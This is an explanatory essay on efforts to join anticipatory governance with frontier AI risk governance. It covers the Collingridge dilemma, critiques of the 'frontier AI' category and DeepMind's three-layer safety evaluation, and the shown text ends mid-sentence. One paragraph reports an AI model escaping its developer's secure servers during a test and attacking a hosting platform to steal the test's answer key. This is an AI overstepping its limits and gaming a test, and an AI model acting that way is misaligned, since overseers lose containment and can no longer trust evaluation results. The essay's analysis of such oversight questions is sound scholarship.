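# Anticipatory governance and frontier AI risk: attempts to join them since 2023

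## The two traditions and how to tell whether they have joined

Anticipatory governance is an approach to steering an emerging technology while its course can still be changed, by using foresight, engaging the public and including social questions in technical work. It comes from science and technology studies (STS), the study of how technology and society shape each other, and its first large trial concerned nanotechnology. Frontier AI risk governance is the set of tests, thresholds, safeguards and rules that companies and governments use to try to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI models. It grew largely out of research on human extinction and other catastrophes. Both aim to act before the damage occurs, but the people who built them mostly read different literature and worried about different harms. Since 2023, some companies, governments and scholars have tried to join them.

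### The Collingridge dilemma

Both traditions face a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge's book, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

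A technology becomes harder to change as suppliers, skills, standards and habits adapt to it. Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, lists the QWERTY keyboard, narrow-gauge railways and light-water nuclear reactors among the designs that crowded out their alternatives and then proved hard to reverse.

One response to the dilemma is to try to know more, sooner. Collingridge's own remedies mostly concerned staying able to correct a mistake, which Collingridge called corrigibility. They included keeping several technical options open to avoid depending on one, choosing designs that still perform tolerably when the planners have guessed wrong, and preferring many small units to a few huge ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these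 remedies. They also find that those writers say little about power, meaning who has to answer to whom for the direction a technology takes.

### Foresight, engagement and integration

In 2003 the US Congress passed a law on nanotechnology research that required social concerns to be integrated into laboratory work and the public to have regular input into decisions. The National Science Foundation then funded a Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University, with $6.2 million for 2005 to 2010, about half of what the centre had asked for. Anticipatory governance became the centre's guiding idea. *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (Barben, Fisher and colleagues, 2008) described it as a collective capacity to imagine and criticise the questions that a new technology raises, and so to shape them. Cynthia Selin, one of the paper's four authors, returned to this definition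 in *Negotiating Plausibility* (2014).

The fullest account of what this meant in practice is *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2010), by the centre's director, David Guston. He places the approach between "doing" and "banning", where most arguments about new technology get stuck, and names three capacities that a society needs.

Foresight means setting out several plausible futures for people to deliberate over. In one exercise, the centre worked with a laboratory designing a table-top device to scan blood, urine or saliva for signs of disease before symptoms appear. Guston reports that the scenario workshop led the scientists to change their research focus. Engagement is two-way communication between researchers and the public. In spring 2008, the centre ran a National Citizens' Technology Forum on nanotechnology and human enhancement in six places across the United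 States. It was modelled on the Danish consensus conference, in which lay citizens study a technology and write a joint judgement of it. Integration means having social scientists and humanities scholars work alongside natural scientists. Twenty laboratory studies in North America, Western Europe and East Asia typically found that the scientists became more aware of their own assumptions and changed some of their laboratory practices.

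Each capacity supports the others. Citizens need several possible futures to discuss, and a social scientist working in a laboratory needs to know what citizens value. Guston concludes that the three have to run together, which requires large, long-term funding.

These are the centre's reports on its own work. The centre had shown that a national forum of citizens could reach discerning judgements, but Guston then asked who would ever run one to influence policy directly. The paper offers no answer beyond a call for the right incentives and political coalitions. So even in the field where anticipatory governance developed, laboratories changed course more readily than governments did.

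Critics also argued that nanotechnology was too indistinct to govern, that the public knew almost nothing about it, and that scholars who work so close to the laboratories become complicit in the laboratories' hubris. In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), Guston replied that giving a hearing to people whom earlier debates left out may not solve the problem of governing technology, but it helps. The complaint about complicity will matter most for AI, where the scholar in the laboratory may be on the company's payroll.

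### Responsible innovation and the upstream public

In 2013 Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten built a broader framework on this base, called responsible innovation, with four dimensions. Anticipation means exploring the possible effects of research, including unintended ones, without claiming to predict them. Inclusion means involving members of the public and others who normally have no say. Reflexivity means that researchers, funders and regulators question their own aims and assumptions. Responsiveness is the "capacity to change shape or direction" when values or circumstances call for it. Stilgoe and Guston write in *Responsible research and innovation* that anticipatory governance had mostly worked through small experiments with willing academics, and that the new framework was meant to connect the findings to the institutions that fund and direct research. Britain's Engineering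 and Physical Sciences Research Council adopted a version of the framework.

Responsiveness is the most demanding of these, because an organisation can hold scenario workshops, consult the public and publish thoughtful reflections on its purposes without changing its product or release date.

The 1975 Asilomar meeting, which STS scholars often cite, shows why they want all four. Molecular biologists met in California to draw up safety guidelines for the new techniques of genetic modification, and many scientists still regard the meeting as a model of self-government. But Stilgoe and Guston report that the participants limited the debate to health and safety and left aside who would own and profit from the technology, so neither scientists nor policymakers were ready for the later fights over industrial biotechnology. The meeting did well at anticipating one class of harm but did badly on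 inclusion.

The British version of the argument concerns timing. In *See-through Science*, Wilsdon and Willis (2004) divide the history of public engagement in Britain into phases. From the mid-1980s the scientific establishment tried to educate a public it considered ignorant. After the mad cow disease scandal and the revolt against genetically modified crops, it turned to dialogue, with focus groups and citizens' juries. But the dialogue tended to cover narrow questions at set stages of development, and its link to the choices scientists made remained unclear. Wilsdon and Willis therefore wanted engagement to move "upstream", to before a technology's main design choices and purposes are settled. The public could then ask who owns the technology, who benefits from it and what it is for, as well as whether it is safe.

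Rogers-Hayden (2007) points out in *Moving engagement upstream* that late engagement may be token, whatever the organisers intend, if commercial or other constraints have already locked in the significant decisions. Genus and Stirling note the criticism that even early engagement can miss the key commitments, which often lie further upstream, in places that no citizens' panel reaches.

### Opening up and closing down

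*"Opening up" and "closing down"* (Stirling, 2008) distinguishes two things that any assessment of a technology can do, however early it involves the public. It can close a choice down by giving decision-makers one recommendation, or open it up by showing how the answer changes with the assumptions, values and options considered, which leaves the decision visibly political.

In an earlier chapter, *Opening up or closing down*, Stirling argued that expert analysis and public participation can each open up or close down. A technical study opens up if it reports how its ranking of options changes under different assumptions, and a citizens' jury closes down if it must reach a single verdict. In the 2012 paper, Stirling goes further and warns that engagement designed to produce consensus can stifle debate as effectively as any narrow risk assessment.

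That paper also sorts the ways in which knowledge falls short:

- Under risk, people feel confident about both the possible outcomes and their probabilities, so they can calculate.
- Under uncertainty, they know the outcomes but have no firm basis for the probabilities.
- Under ambiguity, they disagree about the outcomes themselves. In the quarrel over genetically modified crops, people counted as harm anything from damage to health to corporate control of intellectual property, and no measurement could say which of them had the right definition.
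- Under ignorance, the outcome may be one that nobody has thought of.

Regulators like to treat everything as risk because their methods suit it. Stirling's counterexamples are the thinning of the ozone layer, prion diseases such as mad cow disease, and chemicals that disrupt hormones. In each, the early warnings came from outside formal risk assessment. A capability test for an AI model has the same weakness, since it can only be used to check for an outcome that somebody has already named.

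### Predicting, exploring and questioning futures

"Anticipation" covers several activities, and a good deal of confusion about AI comes from running them together.

Prediction means estimating what is likely to happen and when. An estimate of the year in which AI will be able to design a dangerous virus is a prediction, and events will prove it right or wrong. Exploration means comparing several plausible futures and considering what people would want to do in each. An exercise has worked if the people in it see options or dangers they had missed, whether or not any of the futures comes true. A third activity is examining the images of the future already in circulation to find out where they came from, what assumptions they rest on and whose interests they serve. Stirling gives an example from around 2005, when the president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering spoke in a series of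 broadcast lectures of a "race to advance technology". Because a race has only one track, anyone who accepts this picture can argue about speed but will find it hard to raise the question of direction.

Anticipatory governance is based on exploration and questioning rather than prediction. Guston traces "anticipation" to the Latin for taking something into possession beforehand, which relates it to "capacity" rather than "foresee". The use of "foresight" as the name for one of the tradition's three capacities may have led people to think it depends on prediction.

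The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks the problem is deeper than vocabulary. *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation* argues that preparedness doesn't require even tentative knowledge of the future. Firefighters train for a plane crashing into a nuclear plant, and pilots for engine failure in a storm, by drawing on experience of the world as it is. Nordmann argues that people who focus on imagined futures can miss what is happening now. Fracking, an old idea, surprised technology assessors who expected the future of energy to come from the newest science. He even regards the wish to solve the Collingridge dilemma, by finding the right moment to intervene, as a form of hubris, because it assumes that somebody can control a historical process. He finds a scenario more useful as a proposal for a different way of living, which people can judge good or bad without asking whether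 it will happen.

This objection applies directly to forecasts, and to scenarios that readers take for unfinished forecasts. It applies less to questioning existing images, which Nordmann himself does in making his argument. The appeal to experience is also weaker for AI, because firefighters know what a fire is, while some of the harms that worry AI safety researchers have no close precedent to train on.

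There is better evidence for a more practical worry, that anticipation exercises may not widen people's view of the future. Smolka, Neudert and colleagues, in *Anticipatory alignment work*, studied NeuroSys, a publicly funded German cluster that develops brain-inspired chips for AI. Three of the six researchers worked inside the cluster as social scientists and ran workshops intended to widen its members' view. The members mostly kept to the futures that already dominated, and the need to compete and to transfer technology on time shaped what they could imagine. The study covers one cluster in one country, and the researchers were assessing their own intervention, though that gave them little reason to report a disappointing result. The cluster also combines commercial competition with embedded social scientists, which makes it more like a frontier AI company than a university nanotechnology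 laboratory is.

### Precaution and adaptation

Anticipatory governance and the precautionary principle are related ideas that often go by the same name. The precautionary principle, as governments adopted it at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Stronger versions place the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The principle concerns how to act on a suspected harm, whereas anticipatory governance involves a wider set of people in considering a wider set of futures, including good ones. It doesn't prescribe a particular response, and could lead to a moratorium, a redesign or a faster rollout.

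Adaptive governance comes from the management of fisheries, forests and other shared resources. Managers treat a policy as provisional, monitor its results and revise it as they learn. This approach is close to Collingridge's corrigibility and to the dimension of responsiveness. Adaptive governance relies mainly on lessons from what has already happened, whereas anticipatory governance starts before there are results to monitor. Learning by correction suits harms that are gradual and reversible. Researchers on catastrophic risk have long objected that some mistakes leave nobody able to correct them.

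### Frontier AI risk governance

The second tradition begins with that objection. From the early 2000s, a small group of philosophers and scientists, with centres at Oxford and later Cambridge, studied threats to human survival and soon ranked advanced AI high among them. They feared that a system more capable than its makers might pursue goals its makers did not intend, and that people might use such systems to build biological weapons or attack vital infrastructure. For years they relied on philosophical argument and some mathematics, because no system existed on which to test these fears.

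Large language models changed that because their developers could test them for dangerous abilities, and a set of tools grew up around the tests. Evaluators test whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack or develop a pathogen. Red teams probe the model for failures so that the developer can fix them. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which stronger safeguards are required. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specified measure if a specified capability or risk appears. The models in question are called frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of their day, though the usefulness of this category is disputed.

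OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and in May researchers and the heads of the leading laboratories signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November the British government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes around the same time to test models on the public's behalf, and Japan, Singapore and others followed in 2024. In 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

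An if-then commitment is a fairly good answer to half of the Collingridge dilemma. People agree beforehand what to do if a dangerous ability arrives, so they don't have to forecast when it will. That looks a lot like anticipatory governance. But in this tradition, mostly technical experts have chosen the "ifs", many of them inside the companies, and the commitments include no response to harms these experts leave out.

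The split between the traditions loosely matches the one between the AI ethics and AI safety research communities. "AI ethics" usually means the researchers who study discrimination, surveillance, working conditions, and the concentration of power, mostly in systems already in use. "AI safety" means those who try to make advanced systems reliably do what people intend and to prevent severe harm from them, including loss of human control. The two communities have quarrelled in public. After the pause letter, several prominent ethics researchers replied that it drew attention to imagined future dangers and away from harm that companies were already doing. STS shares concerns with AI ethics but is a different field, and plenty of ethics research involves neither foresight nor the public. A meeting of ethics and safety researchers therefore doesn't prove that anticipatory governance was involved.

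### Three degrees of joining

Joining can mean very little or a great deal. Three invented cases mark the degrees.

The two traditions may share only words. For example, an AI company might revise its safety policy and announce that it now practises "anticipatory governance", while its staff run the same tests as last year and the same managers read the results.

The two traditions share methods when, for example, a government institute that tests medical chatbots for dangerous advice adds a scenario workshop with nurses and patients. Through the workshop, the institute finds failures that the laboratory tests missed, and it publishes them. The developer, however, mentions only the laboratory tests in its conditions for release.

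One sign that the two traditions have joined is that both shape the same decision. For example, a developer wants to release an AI agent that handles claims for disability benefit. Capability tests show that outsiders can trick the agent into handing over personal records. A panel of claimants, convened while the design can still change, finds that people whose claims the agent refuses cannot reach a human. The developer postpones the release until it has fixed both problems, and would have postponed it for either one alone.

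The last clause of that example contains the test. Findings bear on a decision when the decision would have gone differently without them. Outsiders can seldom observe this directly, so they have to look for traces, such as a delayed release, an altered threshold, or a published rule that names the finding as a ground for action. If they find none, a claim of influence is unsupported but not disproved, since companies rarely publish their reasons. The degrees also don't have to come in order, because an organisation could let public findings shape a release without ever having heard of STS.

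How far the two traditions have joined is separate from how well the result works. For example, a company might give a citizens' panel real power over a release but fill the panel with its own customers, which would make the decision shared but poorly inclusive. The following sections therefore judge each case both by the degree of joining and by the four dimensions of anticipation, inclusion, reflexivity and responsiveness.

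## The British definition of "frontier AI" and its critics

A government has to decide which AI models it means before it can test them or set thresholds for them. The British government chose "frontier AI" for the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Sanders and Schneier found the phrase in use as early as 2018 (*How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, 2024), but it became a category for regulators only in July 2023, when a group of policy researchers and company staff proposed rules for it.

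### From dangerous models to the most advanced ones

That group's paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), defined a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models learn from broad data, and people can adapt them to many tasks. Examples of the dangerous abilities included helping a non-expert make a new biological weapon and evading human control. The group did not think that any model then in use had such abilities, but nobody could reliably predict when one would, so they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might.

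"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety", a paper published in July 2023, gave three reasons for treating frontier models separately. First, dangerous abilities can appear without warning, and sometimes users discover them after release. Second, developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is out. Third, abilities spread quickly. When Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) on public websites within a week. Rules for particular settings, such as policing, would therefore miss some of the danger, because nobody could list the users in advance. The paper proposed that regulation begin during development, with safety standards, reporting duties and perhaps licences.

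The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit, redefined frontier AI as general-purpose models that handle many kinds of task and are at least as capable as "today's most advanced models". The definition no longer mentioned danger and instead compared a model's capability with that of other models. In 2023 it mainly covered the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard.

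British officials left powerful narrow systems out of their definition, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Anderljung and colleagues had also left out narrow systems, even dangerous ones. They cited a drug-discovery program that generated more than 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons, when researchers set it to look for poisons. They reasoned that anyone who builds such a system intends the harm or can at least foresee it, so more targeted law can deal with these cases. This is a sensible division of labour, but it means that the "frontier" category can exclude dangerous models, and the British definition can also include models that pose no danger.

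The word "today's" is also ambiguous. If it refers to October 2023, many later models qualify, including small and cheap ones. If it moves with the calendar, a model leaves the category when better ones overtake it, even though it is no less dangerous. Officials seem to have meant the moving version. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* takes its definition from a British government document for the 2024 Seoul summit, which uses the wording "the most advanced models". A moving benchmark suits a summit, where ministers want to discuss the newest systems. It suits a regulator less well, because the obligations on last year's leading model would lapse just as more people learned to copy it. The moving definition is also responsive only to what developers build, not to anything the public has learned or asked for.

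Both definitions also apply to models, although both papers describe how a model's abilities depend on what surrounds it. Anderljung's group compared a model to a carpenter, who can do more with better tools. The UK government's paper described "scaffolds", software that lets a model plan and carry out a long series of steps. Much of the criticism starts from the definitions' focus on the model alone.

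### A category from the industry

Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, called on readers to reject "so-called 'frontier AI'". The article appeared in a journal collection on AI hype. Duarte (2024), one of the collection's editors, grouped it with work on how hype spreads in *As the AI Bubble Deflates, the Ethics of Hype*.

Critics object to the term partly because of where it came from. *Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors, eight of whom listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research lab among their affiliations. Later that July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. In its launch statement, now part of the Forum's *Our purpose*, the companies offered to "support and feed into" the work of governments. By the autumn, the British government had organised a summit around a category that the companies in it had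 helped to define.

Critics also object to what the word "frontier" suggests. Sanders and Schneier write that in American history the idea of a frontier gave people permission for land grabs and exploitation, and they think it could do the same for AI. Like the "race to advance technology" that Stirling criticised, the word implies a direction, since a frontier is there to be pushed forward. *Creating certainty where there is none* (2025), a study of AI as a political concept, argues that talk about AI in general rests on assumptions about time that leave less room for democratic intervention. "Frontier AI" fits that description fairly well, because the category always consists of the newest models.

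The case for rejecting the term also assumes that a government that borrows the companies' word borrows their priorities too. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, supports the weaker claim that terms and metaphors can affect policy agendas and how well laws work. In the British case the evidence is mixed. The UK government's paper lists risks that companies would not choose to advertise, including the concentration of market power and developers' lack of incentives to spend money on safety. One of its eight outside reviewers was Arvind Narayanan, who a few months later published one of the best-known attacks on model-based safety, though the reviewers commented on the paper without endorsing it.

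Defenders of the category can also reply that it picks out the right companies, regardless of who came up with it. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* expected only a few companies to have the resources to build such models in the near term. Inspectors can visit a handful of developers but not the far larger number of firms that build products on their models. This is a good argument for watching those developers, but not for the word "frontier", since "the largest developers" would serve as well. The benefit of watching them is also temporary. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that rivals commonly reproduced or improved on a newly announced result within one or two years, so oversight at the frontier gives society some notice of a new ability before many more people have it.

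In *Frontier AI, Power, and the Public Interest*, Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues observe that governments spoke of a historic turning point and then produced voluntary commitments, non-binding codes and light-touch safety institutes. They want to treat the technology as a global public utility under democratic control, with communities setting the agenda. Dropping the term, as Helfrich's title demands, would not satisfy them, because they want to change who owns and directs the technology.

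### The phishing email

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to asking whether a model is safe before anyone has said where and how people will use it. They do not object to the word "frontier" itself.

They argue that the harm in most misuse comes from what someone does with a model's output, and seldom from the output itself. They add that an attacker can leave the intended use out of the request, so the model cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A developer who blocks the harmful ones will therefore block many harmless ones too, so most defences against misuse have to sit outside the model.

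Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or files. Suppose someone asks a model for a short email that tells an accountant a deadline has moved to this afternoon and asks her to open the attached schedule. The same email could be routine office correspondence from a colleague or an attack by a thief who attaches a malicious file. The model has no access to the attachment, so the developer could not make it refuse the thief without also making it refuse the colleague. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the effort into email scanners, which can check the attachment.

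Even if the context stays the same, with the same thief and the same scanner, a more capable model can increase the risk. A model that only writes emails saves the thief some typing. An agent that can also search the accountant's social media, take over her account, copy the files and hide the traces does the whole job, and can do it to thousands of accountants at once. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize this, and name almost exactly this chain of steps as something red teams should watch for, so that defenders hear of it early. They want outsiders to do the red-teaming, because a developer is better off not finding out that its model can hack if it has no way to prevent it.

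So they would keep capability tests, but use them to warn defenders instead of to judge the model. They make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, which they say the model itself should refuse to produce. They also say that their argument applies less strongly to accidents than to misuse. Cullen O'Keefe, a lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place of use, and that blanket statements either way do not help. Given these exceptions, the two positions differ little in principle.

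Both sides even accept the main premise. Anderljung and colleagues had written that whether a model's action does harm can depend "almost entirely on context" that developers cannot see during development. They concluded that someone must check a model's abilities before release, because nobody can foresee everyone who will use it afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that society should strengthen its defences at the places where attacks occur. Which conclusion is right depends on whether those defences exist and can keep up, which varies by harm. Email filters, for example, have had a couple of decades to improve, but no comparable defence exists for an ability that nobody has seen before.

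The answer has changed most in software security. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor reported that openly released models' ability to automate the search for software flaws added little risk compared with the tools already available. Models have since become far better at finding flaws, so that conclusion is out of date, but the method of asking how much risk a new model adds still works.

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it is to assign blame. *Frontier Panic* (Wakefield, 2026), an essay critical of the alarm that followed, reports that an unreleased OpenAI model hacked its way out of the company's secure servers during an internal test. It then attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the test's answer key. Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, blames the people in charge for running reckless experiments with a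 fairly common kind of agent. His argument has some merit, since a better-guarded test might have contained the model. But the agents of 2023, which the UK government said often got stuck in loops, could hardly have broken out of the same servers. The attack also came before release, when the model had no customers and no pattern of use to study, so a regulator who waited for a context of use would have acted too late.

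### Reliable parts, unsafe systems

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology works in system safety, a branch of engineering that matured through work on software in aircraft and nuclear plants. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) responded to the first full International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had written ahead of the Paris summit in February 2025.

He starts from the view that accidents arise from interactions among machines, operators, procedures and managers, so safety is a property of the whole arrangement, not of any single part. The report's glossary defined a system as one or more models plus components such as interfaces and filters, but not the people who use them, and defined safety as the avoidance of harmful outputs. Someone who works from these definitions will look for remedies in models and filters and tend to overlook staff training, work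 protocols and bans.

Dobbe thinks such a person is measuring reliability rather than safety. A system made of reliable parts can still be dangerous. For example, a facial recognition program that never errs is more useful to someone who wants to persecute a minority. Aviation can be safe even though its weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, because live measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes.

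Dobbe also asks who is responsible for the harms that the report called "unintended" because the users meant no harm. He argues that once a malfunction is known, the developer can foresee it and should not leave a lay user to catch it. Dobbe, an engineer, also raises the question of inclusion from responsible innovation, since the experts did not explain how they chose their list of risks or what it might be missing.

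Dobbe rejects the category more completely than the other critics. *'Safety Washing' at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), his opinion piece for the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, called a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron. He argued that software becomes unsafe when nobody can say what it should and should not do, and that a model for every purpose is the extreme case. He also opposed licensing because he thought a certificate would help companies keep their products secret. He drew a comparison with the Peanut Corporation of America, where nine people died after the chief executive had peanuts that tested positive for salmonella retested until the result was negative. By 2025 he was recommending that many safety-critical organisations avoid general-purpose AI and use something simpler.

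The peanut case only partly supports Dobbe. It ended in a 28-year prison sentence, which favours enforceable rules, and the company's retesting until it got the result it wanted is a reason to have someone else run the tests. A larger difficulty is that system safety works best where the operator wants the system to be safe. A hospital can decline to use a general-purpose model, and an airline can retrain its crews, but neither step stops a stranger from using such a model to attack them. Dobbe's argument is strongest on accidents, where Narayanan and Kapoor's is weaker, and is less useful for addressing deliberate misuse by outsiders.

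The body of the experts' report acknowledged the need for system safety approaches, which Dobbe saw as a sign of progress. But he notes that the point did not appear in the executive summary or the recommendations, the parts that ministers are most likely to read.

### Whose harms count

Before the summit, Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, had raised the political question in *AI safety on whose terms?*, an editorial in *Science* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023). They observed that governments and companies were turning to the young field of AI safety for answers. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on foundation models, and large companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. When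 priorities are set this way, whoever defines "safety" has a large say in which harms get money and staff. Lazar and Nelson judged the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this means placing the risks of an AI system within the wider social systems it belongs to.

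One response is to widen the definition. On the first day of the summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris said that AI safety must cover threats to individuals, communities and institutions as well as to humanity as a whole. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, objected that even this broader version kept policy centred on the idea of "safe AI".

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine how broadly the field defines itself. They consider the simplest possible account, on which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. They find this account appealing but in tension with how safety researchers and organisations actually think and talk. If the field followed it, a study of biased hiring software would count as AI safety research, and much of Lazar and Nelson's complaint would no longer apply.

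Dobbe's discipline, system safety, has the same problem. For decades, its engineers focused on physical harm to people, property and the environment. According to *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025), they now face growing pressure to include the ways AI can reinforce systemic harms. Looking at the whole system does not settle which of its effects are harms. More engineering will not resolve that question, which is an example of what Stirling called ambiguity.

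The usual defence is that one category need not cover everything. Anderljung and colleagues presented frontier regulation as one part of a broader set of policies and called for urgent action on the systems already in use. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on a forum where many safety researchers write, recommends "frontier AI" for discussing the most advanced models of the moment, and warns that governance should not stop at them. A narrow category also helps testers, who need a harm specific enough to test for. But the defence works only if somebody pays for the other policies, and Lazar and Nelson doubted that when they mentioned the cuts.

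Anderljung's group had also said that deciding exactly which models the rules should cover was not their role and would take input from a wider range of people. Dobbe complained that the Bletchley guest list left out groups already suffering most from harmful systems. If so, the summit did badly on inclusion when it mattered most.

Lazar and Nelson, unlike Dobbe, ask for an addition. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* cites their editorial in support of extending safety work to the institutions around a model. According to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), Lazar helped run a meeting between safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability two weeks after Bletchley. His *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025) uses "frontier AI" without scare quotes. Researchers on the two sides had begun to share a vocabulary and some questions,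 but the definition does not reflect this, and officials carried it over to Seoul almost unchanged.

### The frontier in law

A statute needs a more precise definition than a summit does, because companies must be able to tell whether the law applies to them. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, discusses several possible bases for a legal definition, including technical inputs, measures of capability and the context of deployment.

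California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 defines a frontier model by an input, as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It reserves the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act does not use the word "frontier" and regulates "general-purpose AI".

*Frontier AI Regulation* had already given the figure of 10²⁶, as an amount of computing probably greater than any model's training had used by then. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that policymakers had settled on it "rather arbitrarily". Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, calls computing power a workable proxy but wants definitions that are based on capability and change as it changes.

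Sexton's caution is well founded. As computing gets cheaper, developers will cross a fixed threshold with models that are far from the most advanced. Better data and algorithms can also produce a leading model with less computing, as Anderljung and colleagues warned at the outset, so a developer could reach the frontier while staying under the threshold. California's revenue test does at least consider the company as well as the model. The definition doesn't take into account where people will use the model or who might be harmed there.

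## Google DeepMind's three-layer safety evaluation

A legal definition of which models must be tested leaves open what the tests should cover. In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, thirteen researchers at Google DeepMind argued in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) that evaluators should examine a model together with the people who use it and the institutions around it.

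The proposal was a deliberate attempt to join the two traditions. It cited Collingridge, called evaluation a core component of responsible innovation, and took up Lazar and Nelson's complaint that safety work was too narrowly technical. The team also hoped that one framework could serve both researchers who study bias and those who worry about new kinds of cyberattack.

### Capability, human interaction and systemic impact

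At the capability layer, evaluators examine a system's technical parts on their own, mostly the model's outputs but also its training data and the filters around it. They may run a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with scored answers), pay people to rate the outputs, or have testers try to provoke failures. Weidinger and colleagues give the main responsibility to the developer, who knows the system best, though they see good reasons for outside auditors to run such tests too. Capability tests are cheap enough to repeat throughout training. But they measure only a proxy for harm, since a model that writes a false medical claim has not yet misled anybody. The proxy may also be badly made, as in one test of stereotyping that counted harmless word pairs such as "Norwegian" and "salmon".

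At the human interaction layer, researchers study people using the system by running psychology experiments, watching users at work or analysing records from a deployed product. They can learn whether people trust the system too much, whether it works equally well for different groups, and how hard it would be for a malicious user to get something dangerous out of it. The companies that build applications are best placed to do this because they know the users and hold the data. These studies are slow and expensive, and the volunteers are often unrepresentative. An effect too small to detect among a few hundred volunteers may still matter when millions of people use the system.

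The systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment. One group of economists, for example, compared activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, across places with different levels of access to ChatGPT. Evaluators can also run pilot projects, carry out impact assessments or make forecasts. Governments and other third parties are best placed to do this work, since they know the affected sectors and can monitor them for years. They have difficulty separating the model's effect from other changes over the same period.

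Despite the name, the layers are not stages. An economist can study what a comparable technology did to employment before the new model exists.

This idea of adding context comes from system safety, the engineering discipline that Dobbe later used to criticise the experts' report. Earlier safety engineers divided a plant into components, worked out how each could fail and added up the results. Nancy Leveson, the engineer Weidinger and colleagues mainly rely on, argued that this approach fails where software and people interact freely. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that context determines whether a capability does harm, and they adopt the rule that a hazard costs far more to fix late than early.

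The DeepMind paper adopts the diagnosis more fully than the practice. It still defines an "AI system" as a trained model plus any fine-tuning and filters, close to the definition Dobbe objected to, and treats people as context for that system. It calls for evaluators to integrate the results from all three layers, but gives no procedure for deciding what to do when a model scores well on a benchmark and a user study raises concerns.

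### Misinformation at each layer

The paper's worked example is misinformation. In May 2023 an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly dipped. A capability test could have shown that image generators can produce a convincing image of an explosion, but not that news outlets would report it as real.

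Evaluators at the capability layer mostly measure factual accuracy. They check a model's statements against Wikipedia, or use a benchmark such as TruthfulQA, which measures how often a model gives false answers learned from human writing. Accuracy is a poor guide to harm because it doesn't distinguish believable falsehoods, which can do damage, from obvious ones, such as a video of a cat scuba diving. So evaluators also try to measure how realistic the output looks, but automated scores often disagree with what people perceive.

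Experiments at the human interaction layer can directly measure what people believe. Several studies found that AI-generated falsehoods deceived people more easily than human-written ones. Others found that putting warning labels on some items may lead people to trust the unlabelled ones more, an effect that testing a labelling tool's accuracy at detecting fakes could not reveal.

At the systemic layer, researchers would track public trust in the news, or the share of synthetic material in what people read and watch. Weidinger and colleagues say that foresight exercises can anticipate such harms, but that nobody can measure them until people have used the system widely for some time. Results at different layers could also conflict. If a model makes fewer mistakes, its users may stop checking it, and the remaining mistakes may spread further.

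### What the surveys counted

To find out how much of this work already existed, Weidinger and colleagues gathered every evaluation that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. They included only those that someone had actually applied to a generative AI system, and sorted them by type of output, type of harm and layer. They found three gaps:

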